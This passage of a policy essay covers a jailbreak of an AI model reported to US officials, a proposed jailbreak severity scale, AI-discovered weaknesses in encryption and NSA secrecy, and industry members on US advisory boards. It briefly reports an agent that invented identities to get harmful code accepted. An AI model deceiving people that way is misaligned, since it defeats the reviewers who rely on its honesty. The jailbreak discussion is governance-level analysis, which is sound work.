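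The five other companies are harder to judge because the reporting doesn't name them. If they were Anthropic's competitors, officials may have mistaken calls from interested parties for independent confirmation. If they were customers or security firms with their own test results, their calls deserved more weight.

It is also unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the jailbreak on a call scheduled to discuss something else. Nolan reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. The first two accounts could both be true if an official asked for general impressions and Jassy volunteered the jailbreak. But if officials did ask,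 they chose a company with a large financial interest in the answer, and they should have arranged for a second tester at the same time.

A company that reports on a partner or rival can mislead officials without saying anything false. Suppose it accurately reports that a competitor's model completes 10 of 20 dangerous tasks, but its own model would complete 12. Officials who act on the report will restrict the less dangerous model. Nothing suggests that Amazon held back such a comparison, but its report led to action against one model before the government had published any comparison with others.

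Officials could guard against this with a few requirements. A company that reports a flaw in someone else's model should disclose any investment in the developer, contracts with it and competing products, and say whether an official asked for the test. It should provide enough evidence for others to repeat the result. The developer should see that evidence and have a chance to reply. Testers with no stake in the result should try the same technique on other models, including the reporting company's own.

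### No channel, no scale and no published check

Amazon told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure requires. But within two days of the launch, before Anthropic had fixed anything, the government learned of the problem through a conversation between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* shows that its member firms already had a way to share jailbreaks with one another. They had no comparable channel to the government, and the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had ordered on June 2 was not due until early July.

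Anthropic and the government also had no shared measure of a jailbreak's severity, and no agreed threshold at which one would justify a patch, a pause or a recall. Officials heard that someone had broken the safeguards, and Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow.

It is also unclear whether any government expert tested the jailbreak before Lutnick's letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When lawmakers asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's testing center, according to S&P Global (2026). Neither the bureau nor the center has published an assessment from before the letter. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, because this kind of letter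 doesn't require their review.

Officials who believed that criminals were already using the jailbreak had good reason not to wait weeks. A pause of two or three days, with written reasons and a deadline for the testing center to report, would have protected the public in the meantime and given Anthropic a specific finding to answer. If the government's account of the calls is right, Anthropic could have offered such a pause itself and perhaps kept Mythos 5 running for defenders.

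CNAS proposes a permanent process run by the testing center and the NSA. They would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each one, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity and decide what to tell the public. A minor jailbreak would call for a patch, a more serious one for checks on users' identity, and the worst for a shutdown. This process would have supplied most of what was missing in June. The NSA would be an awkward judge of Anthropic, though, because it uses the company's models and had reportedly lobbied for controls on them.

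The legal basis for the letter is also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and relied on powers never designed for AI systems that people use over the internet. No court had ruled on that view when the government lifted the controls. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary early-access system. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners after talking to officials, and said it didn't want such reviews to become the long-term default.

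### The jailbreak severity scale

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The company that reported the jailbreak and the company whose model had it were therefore both among the authors. The draft has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
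| Capability gain | Tools that anyone can get already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

In the early July version, Anthropic adds the four scores to reach a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0.

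Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's jailbreak would probably score zero as well, going by Anthropic's own tests. The first criterion turns Anthropic's main argument from June into a rule, which gives outsiders a reason to examine it. The rule is sensible, though, and CNAS independently reached a similar one. CNAS's proposed scale also covers how dangerous the unlocked material is and whether people could already get it. Unlike Anthropic's draft, it has a separate criterion for whether a jailbreak keeps working through long tasks by an AI agent, which matters for cyberattacks with many steps.

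One weakness of the scale is that its baseline rises as models improve. If five companies' models can all help with a serious attack, a jailbreak that unlocks the same help in a sixth gives the attacker little more and may score zero, even though the public is in more danger than before. The scale therefore doesn't capture Jassy's worry about all frontier models. It is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but officials also need to decide separately how much danger they will accept from AI models in general.

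The score is also likely to depend on who assigns it, since a developer will tend to find that other tools could do the same thing and a rival will tend to find that they couldn't. Politico reported in June that Anthropic and the government would develop the framework jointly, but in the published draft the companies write it and the government is one of several sources of feedback. Anthropic has also promised government testers computing power and help from its staff. That would speed up their work, but the testing center would then depend on a developer for some of the resources it needs to check that developer's claims.

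The scale was still a proposal in November 2026. Ferreira (2026) reported on November 10, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. The proposed system also grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. The Forum's six members in June were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developer of Grok, one of the two models FAR.AI had broken for less than $300, was not a member.

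## Weaknesses in encryption found by Anthropic and OpenAI

Between November 30 and December 5, 2026, AI companies disclosed two sets of findings about encryption. Anthropic published the first set as four mathematical papers that anyone could check. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the second set to the US government, and neither the companies nor any official has told the public which encryption methods it affects.

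### How encryption depends on hard problems

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A shopper and an online store have never met to agree on a secret key, so they rely on public-key cryptography. In its simplest form, the store publishes a public key that anybody can use to scramble a message, and keeps a private key that unscrambles it. The messages are safe only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. Software companies use similar mathematics to sign their updates, so that computers can recognize forged ones.

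RSA, the first fully practical method of this kind, dates from 1978. It relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quicker than finding 53 and 61 from 3,233. For a 925-digit number, as in a 3,072-bit RSA key, no publicly known method could find the primes on today's computers in any useful time.

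SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, points out that people have studied factoring for about 350 years. Nobody has published a proof that factoring is hard, so the main reason to trust RSA is that people have not found an easy way to do it in all that time. A mathematical discovery could therefore weaken an encryption method even if every program using it is free of bugs. Users would then have to switch methods, which usually takes much longer than installing a patch.

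The discovery that experts have feared most is how to build a large enough quantum computer, which would calculate with the quantum states of particles and could quickly factor the large numbers that some encryption relies on. Nobody has built one, and predictions vary widely about when someone will. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that researchers expect to be hard for quantum computers too. NIST, which sets American standards for civilian encryption, ran an open process over several years to choose such methods and released the first standards in 2024.

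### Four papers on lattice cryptography

Two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the crossings on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is very hard without secret information about the grid. Both standards use structured lattices, which repeat a pattern to make keys smaller and software faster. Unstructured lattices are less efficient, but they may give an attacker less to exploit.

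Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. Its running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured piece, while the running time of a typical exponential attack grows as 2^n. If n doubles from 256 to 512, 2^n grows by a factor of 2^256, but n^(log n), with base-2 logarithms, grows by a factor of only about 131,000, from 2^64 to 2^81. Making lattices of this kind bigger would therefore add much less protection against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

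That comparison leaves out the attack's enormous fixed overhead. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, estimated it with the help of AI models. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Both standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more pieces, so the result doesn't directly describe how they scale.

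The panel concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking NIST's standards and needed vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, agrees that the attack doesn't break lattice cryptography. But the panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and it doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

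The papers' reassuring results received less attention. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. The panel considers these results meaningful evidence for their security.

NIST (2026) announced on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to adopt them faster, starting with their most critical systems. The panel recommended continuing the transition too, because any delay would prolong reliance on older encryption that a quantum computer could break far more easily. The panel also wants NIST to standardize more methods based on different mathematics, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

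Anthropic had shown the results to several panel members on November 16, two weeks before publishing them, and had also shared them with the government. The panel's verdict came out on the same day as the papers, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of how serious the attack was, and they can redo the panel's estimate if they doubt it.

### Weaknesses in encryption already in use

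*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced the second disclosure on December 2. The US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the companies or the systems.

The Financial Times named Anthropic and OpenAI on Thursday, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The companies confirmed this on Saturday in a joint statement that each posted (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately, "in recent months", while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

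The companies and agencies have not revealed:

- which encryption methods are weaker than people thought, and by how much
- how the attacks work, or whether they need a quantum computer
- what an attack would cost, and who could afford it
- exactly when each company made its discovery

The companies describe "close consultation" with the government on what to disclose and when. They don't explain who made the final decision or whether the two sides disagreed. Some other businesses knew something before the public did. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Cloudflare, endorsed the government's advice on the day it appeared, and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something", according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

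### An urgent notice and a calm one

The agencies said in their joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

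Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, thinks the agencies wrote the calm message for the general public. The urgent one was for people who run classified and military networks. Some of their secrets must last for decades, and an enemy can record encrypted messages today and read them once an attack becomes practical. Bellovin writes in SMBlog that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while few people need to hide their shopping history for that long.

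The wording of the joint statement also does not rule out an immediate threat. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, suggests that a threat could be immediate without being widespread if only a few organizations can afford the attack. This reading is consistent with Britain's account.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he saw no immediate threat, didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and called it "the domain of national security". Britain had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse said questions about who made it and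 why the details were secret were "for NSA".

Whitehouse's statement is the closest thing the public has to an outside check. A second government's experts have endorsed the finding, but they learned of it from the NSA, and Whitehouse did not explain how they tested it.

The planned dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography differ by years:

| Organization | What it plans to move | Deadline |
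| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, with critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 |
| British organizations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal government | Most important systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures |
| US federal government | Everything else | 2035 |

Britain kept its timetable, though Whitehouse stressed that the dates "aren't optional". The American dates come from an order President Trump signed in June. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST plans to publish a faster schedule for retiring older methods.

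Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own dates forward from "several years out". They know what the weaknesses are and are paying for the work themselves, so their choice suggests they take the danger seriously. That doesn't mean a hospital needs to finish by 2027. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to target the two companies, and the companies can change their systems more easily than a hospital can replace a scanner with encryption built into its hardware.

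### What secrecy protects

The case for hiding the method of attack is strong. Unlike the gap in DNA screening or the software flaws that Mythos Preview found, a mathematical weakness has no maintainer who can quietly repair it. It affects everything that uses the encryption method, including phones, bank machines and routers, and replacing the method everywhere takes years. If the companies published a working attack now, anyone able to carry it out could do so long before most users had switched to a new method.

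Defenders also don't need to understand the attack to protect themselves, because they can switch to the replacement that NIST has already standardized. A warning to switch is enough for most organizations, and it helps attackers much less than publishing the method would.

But the companies can't count on the secret lasting until the repairs are finished. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, so others may soon do the same. A source quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, has warned that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her warning in the statement in which they refuse to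 publish their methods. A company can continue research and keep the results private, but her warning implies that privacy will help only for a limited time.

### What secrecy costs

Without more information, people can't judge how much to spend or how fast to move. Suppose a clinic sends a patient's file in 2028, must keep it private for 20 years, and plans to switch to post-quantum cryptography in 2030. If a foreign spy agency records the file and can afford the attack by 2035, it can read the file 13 years too early, and the clinic should switch sooner. If nobody can afford the attack before 2050, the present plan is good enough, and the clinic might do better to spend the money fixing ordinary software flaws. To decide, the clinic needs a rough idea of the attack's cost, but not its method.

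Experts have tried to work out the missing facts from public clues. The NSA's guidance tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods, and Valsorda used the list to infer which ones the discovery affects. The inference could be wrong, because Matishak and Martin note that the NSA didn't describe any listed method as broken or weakened, and had not approved any of them for national security systems. Valsorda is already planning changes based on it, so if it is wrong, engineers may be replacing the wrong thing first. If it is right, a capable attacker can make the same inference, and keeping the method's name secret mostly withholds it from ordinary users.

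Rumors also spread faster than advice. Prince told people "do not ignore this" and to assume the problem affected two whole families of encryption. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, reports that Prince then walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack does not find very clear. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the notices.

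Soghoian, an independent security researcher, worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade that costs more and knocks important systems offline. The fear is reasonable, though a fuller announcement might also have caused some panic. The timing made matters worse, because people read on Monday that an AI model had found an attack on post-quantum cryptography, and on Wednesday the NSA told them to adopt it at once. Until Britain separated the two findings on Thursday, a sensible manager might have decided to wait, against the advice of every agency and the CIRG panel.

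Organizations can take precautions without knowing which encryption method is weak. The CIRG panel recommends systems in which an organization can replace one method quickly without rebuilding the rest. It also encourages hybrids that combine methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, likewise warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to and that their plans need to keep up.

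### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA's spying conflicts with its defensive work when somebody reports a weakness in encryption that both Americans and foreigners use. The agency's code-breakers could benefit from every month that foreign targets keep using the weak method.

Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, which the companies say "have always existed". The NSA has long claimed to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which is some evidence that the NSA didn't know, but Britain got its information from the NSA. Only people with access to classified material could settle the question. The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. Soghoian considers the procedure biased, and nobody has announced whether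 officials used it here.

The NSA's conduct so far doesn't suggest that it wants to preserve the weakness. It announced that the weakness existed and urged people to stop relying on older methods, which makes the weakness less useful to its own spies. Valsorda also notes that the NSA accepted a widely available hybrid it had previously advised against. Some people had suspected a hidden motive for that advice, but he thinks the change makes the agency's stated reason, a preference for simplicity, more believable.

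Even so, the NSA's advice is harder to trust because the public can't see the evidence. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community regards the NSA as a malicious actor, yet the agency has given the public more technical information about the discovery than anyone else. He thinks NIST should speak for the government because it sets the civilian standards. NIST's December 3 statement doesn't name any weakened method and appears to address only the lattice papers.

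Soghoian also wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. As he understands it, those who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and risk losing access if they speak. The lattice papers suggest a practical compromise in which officials could give the secret findings to a panel like CIRG and let it publish a short verdict on what an attack would cost, whether it needs a quantum computer, and when the rest should be released. Panel members would keep the method secret but could contradict the NSA if it exaggerated or understated the danger.

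### Restrictions on further research

The NSA is considering much wider secrecy. Geo News, citing two unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Anthropic's pause began in October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. The NSA has also sent the companies proposed rules that would require staff to have security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a "first look" at significant code-breaking findings. It is unclear whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately said they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

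Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such research happens and who sees it, because code-breaking is a "huge national security issue". Soghoian replied that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Researchers abroad can continue while American laboratories wait. Some foreign cryptographers fear that officials will classify the cryptographers' work and then forbid them to read it. The US government tried to control advanced encryption programs in the 1990s and failed.

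The pause also stops the work that would give defenders an early warning. Companies test how well their models can break encryption so that people can replace weak methods before an enemy attacks them. The CIRG panel also wants companies to publish which systems they tried to break, how hard they tried and which ones held. A list of failed attacks would help engineers choose a replacement, and attackers would learn little from it, so keeping it secret is hard to justify.

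This doesn't fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because the pressure seems to come mainly from the government. But the rules could favor large companies, which can hire cleared staff and keep in regular contact with the NSA more easily than universities or startups can. The rules would also make the NSA a gatekeeper for discoveries that its own code-breakers might want to use. If the agency does see discoveries first, the rules should set a deadline for it to tell NIST and users of the affected method, and have someone outside the agency decide any request for more time.

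## Industry members on advisory boards and in temporary government posts

Governments also appoint technologists to advisory boards and temporary government jobs. This lets engineers correct mistakes before they become policy, but it also lets investors help write policies that raise the value of their own shares. American laws on how advisory boards work and what people in government may own are meant to limit that danger.

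### The US rules

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that include outsiders and advise the president or a federal agency. Its main demands are these:

- The members' points of view must be "fairly balanced".
- The committee needs protection from improper influence, whether by a special interest or by the official who appointed it.
- Meetings must be open to the public unless there is a legal reason to close them, such as classified material.
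- The public must have access to the minutes and most working papers.
- A government employee, the designated federal officer, must approve and attend each meeting.

The Act's requirement of balance is weak in practice, because the Act doesn't define balance and judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce it. The Act also exempts groups made up entirely of federal employees. In 2005 a federal appeals court applied this exemption to Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, though the plaintiffs alleged that energy lobbyists had taken part in its work. The court held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. A president who wants industry's advice in private can therefore appoint a few officials and have them consult executives.

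A criminal statute bars executive branch employees from working on a "particular matter" that affects their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer. A contract counts as a particular matter, as does a rule for a single industry. A broad policy that affects many industries usually doesn't, so someone with AI shares may be free to advise on a national technology strategy.

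A special government employee is someone an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. These employees can keep their outside jobs, and most disclose their finances only to ethics officials. The conflict-of-interest statute still applies to them, but not to committee members who serve as representatives, openly speaking for a group such as an industry or a union.

Officials can waive a conflict if the financial interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the person's work. For members of advisory committees, they can also waive it if they decide that the need for the person's expertise outweighs the conflict. When they judge whether a holding is small, they may compare it with the person's total wealth, which favors the rich. A $10 million stake is only 1% of a billionaire's fortune, but it is still a strong reason to care about a policy.

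### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Its members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Moore of Google's cloud business and Eric Horvitz, who later led Microsoft's test of DNA screening. Another member, Andy Jassy, ran Amazon's cloud business at the time and in 2026 told officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak. Most of the rest came from universities, research institutes, investment firms or earlier government jobs. No member represented a labor, consumer or civil-liberties group.

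CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he led the commission. He had not disclosed them publicly. Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that this was legal but a conflict of interest. Both points seem right. The commission urged the government to spend far more on AI, which would tend to help nearly any AI investor, but such broad advice is hard to treat as a "particular matter" under conflict-of-interest law.

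At first, the commission worked mostly in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, asked for its records and sued in September 2019. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency and had to follow the Freedom of Information Act. The government then argued that an agency couldn't also be an advisory committee. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that the commission could be both, so it had to open its meetings too.

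The commission held its first public meeting that July. NSCAI's *Staff List* shows that its director of operations also served as the designated federal officer that the Advisory Committee Act requires. But by the second ruling, the commission had already sent Congress an interim report and a first set of detailed recommendations. Outsiders could still contest the final report, published in March 2021, but they had missed the period when the members were choosing what to study.

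Several of its recommendations became law, partly because it supplied draft legislation that congressional committees could use:

- The defense act passed in January 2021 gave the Pentagon's AI center a direct line to the department's leaders.
- The same act set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data. A pilot began in January 2024.
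- The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry. The commission had called for large subsidies, but so had many others, so it is hard to say how much its advice mattered.

Congress did not create the Digital Service Academy that the commission wanted, a university to train technologists for government.

The research resource shows how hard it is to separate public from private benefit. It could help universities examine AI models without depending on their developers. But if the government rents the computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, it pays companies whose employees recommended the project.

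The commission mainly shaped policy. Its report warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, but researchers had been writing about both for years. Its central message was that the United States could fall behind China, which officials already feared.

### An advisory committee with a broader membership

The 2021 defense act also led to a standing body, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) lists 23 members. Twelve came from companies or a software trade group, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Six were academics, and five came from unions or nonprofits.

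In March 2024 the committee heard from 15 experts on AI safety and put a recording of the meeting online. Footnotes attribute most of the committee's findings to particular speakers. For example, the finding that evidence of catastrophic AI risks was "for now, largely speculative" rests on the testimony of two computer scientists. That finding is now out of date for cyberattacks, and the footnotes show readers whose judgment to question.

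NAIAC didn't identify an unforeseen risk either, but it found a gap in testing. It reported that 86% of evaluations of generative AI measured what a system could do, not how people used it or how it affected society. It therefore advised the US testing center to study everything from bias in simple systems to chemical and biological dangers, a much broader range than the center's current instructions cover.

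Four of the six members who helped prepare the document worked for companies, but it doesn't read like a list of industry demands. It calls for public money for research and for studies of a system's effects before and after release. But neither of its two recommendations would have required companies to do anything.

### The Homeland Security board

Companies had a larger share of the seats on the AI Safety and Security Board, which Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced in April 2024. Thirteen of its 22 members were corporate chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. The heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum represented businesses that might depend on AI. Other members included civil-rights leaders, a governor, a mayor, academics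 and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence.

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, compared the arrangement to foxes guarding a henhouse. Mayorkas wanted people who were developing AI or running essential services, and deliberately left out social media companies. A chief executive can make promises on a company's behalf, which an engineer can't. But the head of a company with thousands of employees is unlikely to be the one who notices a flaw such as a model following instructions hidden in a maintenance log.

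President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had directed the department to create the board under a law that lets the secretary exempt such committees from the Advisory Committee Act, which requires balance and openness.

The board's main product was a voluntary framework, published in November 2024, on who should do what to keep AI safe in critical infrastructure. It advised cloud companies to watch for suspicious customers, developers to test for dangerous abilities, and operators of essential services to keep people involved in important decisions. The framework sorted the dangers into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and design failures. The department had already used these three categories in its guidelines that April, so the board helped divide up responsibility for known risks.

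In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had created the board, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The board had lasted about nine months. A body that exists only by executive order can end before anyone learns whether the companies followed its advice.

### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab. The Army named their unit Detachment 201, expected about 120 hours of work a year from each, and let them keep their company jobs.

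The Army said the four would not work on matters involving their employers. This is hard to arrange because companies like Palantir and OpenAI sell general-purpose software. If one of the four advises the Army to buy AI planning tools without mentioning a supplier, his company may still be one of the few that can bid.

Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Negotiations must have started well before, so the timing isn't evidence that Weil's commission helped, but it shows how soon such an appointment can look bad. The unit's purpose was to help the Army adopt technology faster. Its members weren't assigned to look for dangers, though they might notice one along the way.

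### David Sacks and the White House waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had much more influence over AI policy. Trump chose him in December 2024 to advise the White House on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks became a special government employee and stayed at his firm, Craft Ventures. A January 2025 order, reproduced by Counsel Stack, made his office jointly responsible for writing the administration's AI plan.

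The White House gave Sacks an ethics waiver for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI in June. According to the first waiver, he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto investments, including at least $85 million of his own. In November, The New York Times reported that he still held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest.

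The number of investments is a poor measure of how much he stood to gain, because many may have been tiny shares held through funds. The larger problem was that the public filings omitted the value of his remaining stakes. If they had given a range of values for each holding, as the filings of senior full-time officials must, outsiders could have judged the waivers.

Democratic senators also asked whether Sacks had kept to the 130-day limit, which allows an average of two and a half days a week. He held the post for about 14 months. The limit is meant to keep full-time officials from using rules written for occasional advisers, but it does little unless somebody publishes the number of days worked.

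Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes him as still influential. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that an official, Ryan Baasch, was continuing Sacks's work inside the White House. Sacks called Trump to oppose the early-access order two months after leaving, and the rules on waivers and working days can't do much about a friend's personal access to the president.

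He, too, mainly shaped policy. None of the reporting credits him with finding a danger that officials had missed, and his best-known intervention delayed a system meant to find such dangers.

### Researchers in testing jobs

Britain, by contrast, has given many of its industry hires technical work at UK AISI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, from Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, who led the task force that became the institute, was an investor in AI companies. When the government appointed him in 2023, it announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models.

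The institute doesn't rely only on former company staff. Transformer reports that the institute's interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ.

UK AISI has found risks that were new to the developers, including universal jailbreaks and the agent that invented identities to get harmful code accepted. That record probably owes a lot to its staff having models to test, time to attack them and a duty to write down what they find. An advisory board that meets a few times a year has none of these, however expert its members are.

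Collin Burns could have brought similar experience to the US testing center. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was known for research on how a weak supervisor might control a stronger AI model. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post article based on anonymous sources, reports that Burns started on a Monday in April 2026 and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic because the company was in a dispute with the administration.

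The Commerce Department gave a milder account. According to Mitchell, a department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still completing his entry paperwork when the department chose Chris Fall. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's reporting, the White House acted after it realized where Burns had worked.

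Burns had a conflict of interest, since he would have supervised tests of his former employer's models. Under existing federal ethics rules, a new official should normally stay out of matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless the agency decides otherwise. A deputy could have overseen the tests of Anthropic's models. That would have been awkward because the center was small and Anthropic was one of the main developers, but dismissing Burns deprived the center of all his knowledge, including what he knew about other developers' models. The dismissal may also discourage other researchers from leaving a company for a government job that could end within a week.

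### Pay, shares and recusal

The argument for hiring from industry starts with the shortage of people who understand frontier models. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) attributes this shortage to pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make people sell their investments. The brief, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, proposes a special hiring authority for AI experts and a part-time reserve of technologists. It also calls for Congress to fund the US Tech Force, a corps of engineers that the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to speed up the government's use of AI. *Trump’s New Tech Force to Consist of ‘Elite Corps of Engineers’* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that large technology companies are partners in the program.

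Well-known recruits may attract others. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, with a team drawn partly from the private sector. He hoped the team would be "a magnet for other talented members of the tech community", according to the department's own report of the speech, by Lopez. He was speaking at the headquarters of SpaceX, a major Pentagon contractor.

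The case against these appointments concerns both money and habits of thought. An official who holds shares in a company, or hopes to return to a job there, has a reason to go easy on it. Selling the shares doesn't remove the hope of a job. Someone who has spent ten years at AI companies may also sincerely believe that what is good for the industry is good for the country, much as the bank regulators Kwak describes came to identify with bankers.

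Mahmood is right that forced sales deter people, especially those whose wealth is in a private company with shares that are hard to sell. But weakening the rule would remove the public's clearest protection. Congress could instead let special government employees who must sell delay the capital gains tax if they reinvest in approved assets, as full-time officials already can. That would reduce the cost of a required sale and make a waiver harder to justify.

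Recusal, which means staying out of decisions that affect a particular company, works better for testers than for policy advisers. An engineer can test four developers' models and leave a fifth developer's to a colleague, but an adviser on national AI policy can't avoid decisions that affect one company, because nearly every choice affects all of them. The strictest financial rules should therefore apply to people who set policy. In the cases above, Britain required Hogarth to sell investments, while the White House gave Sacks waivers and American law let Schmidt keep investing.

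### The Super Intelligence Force

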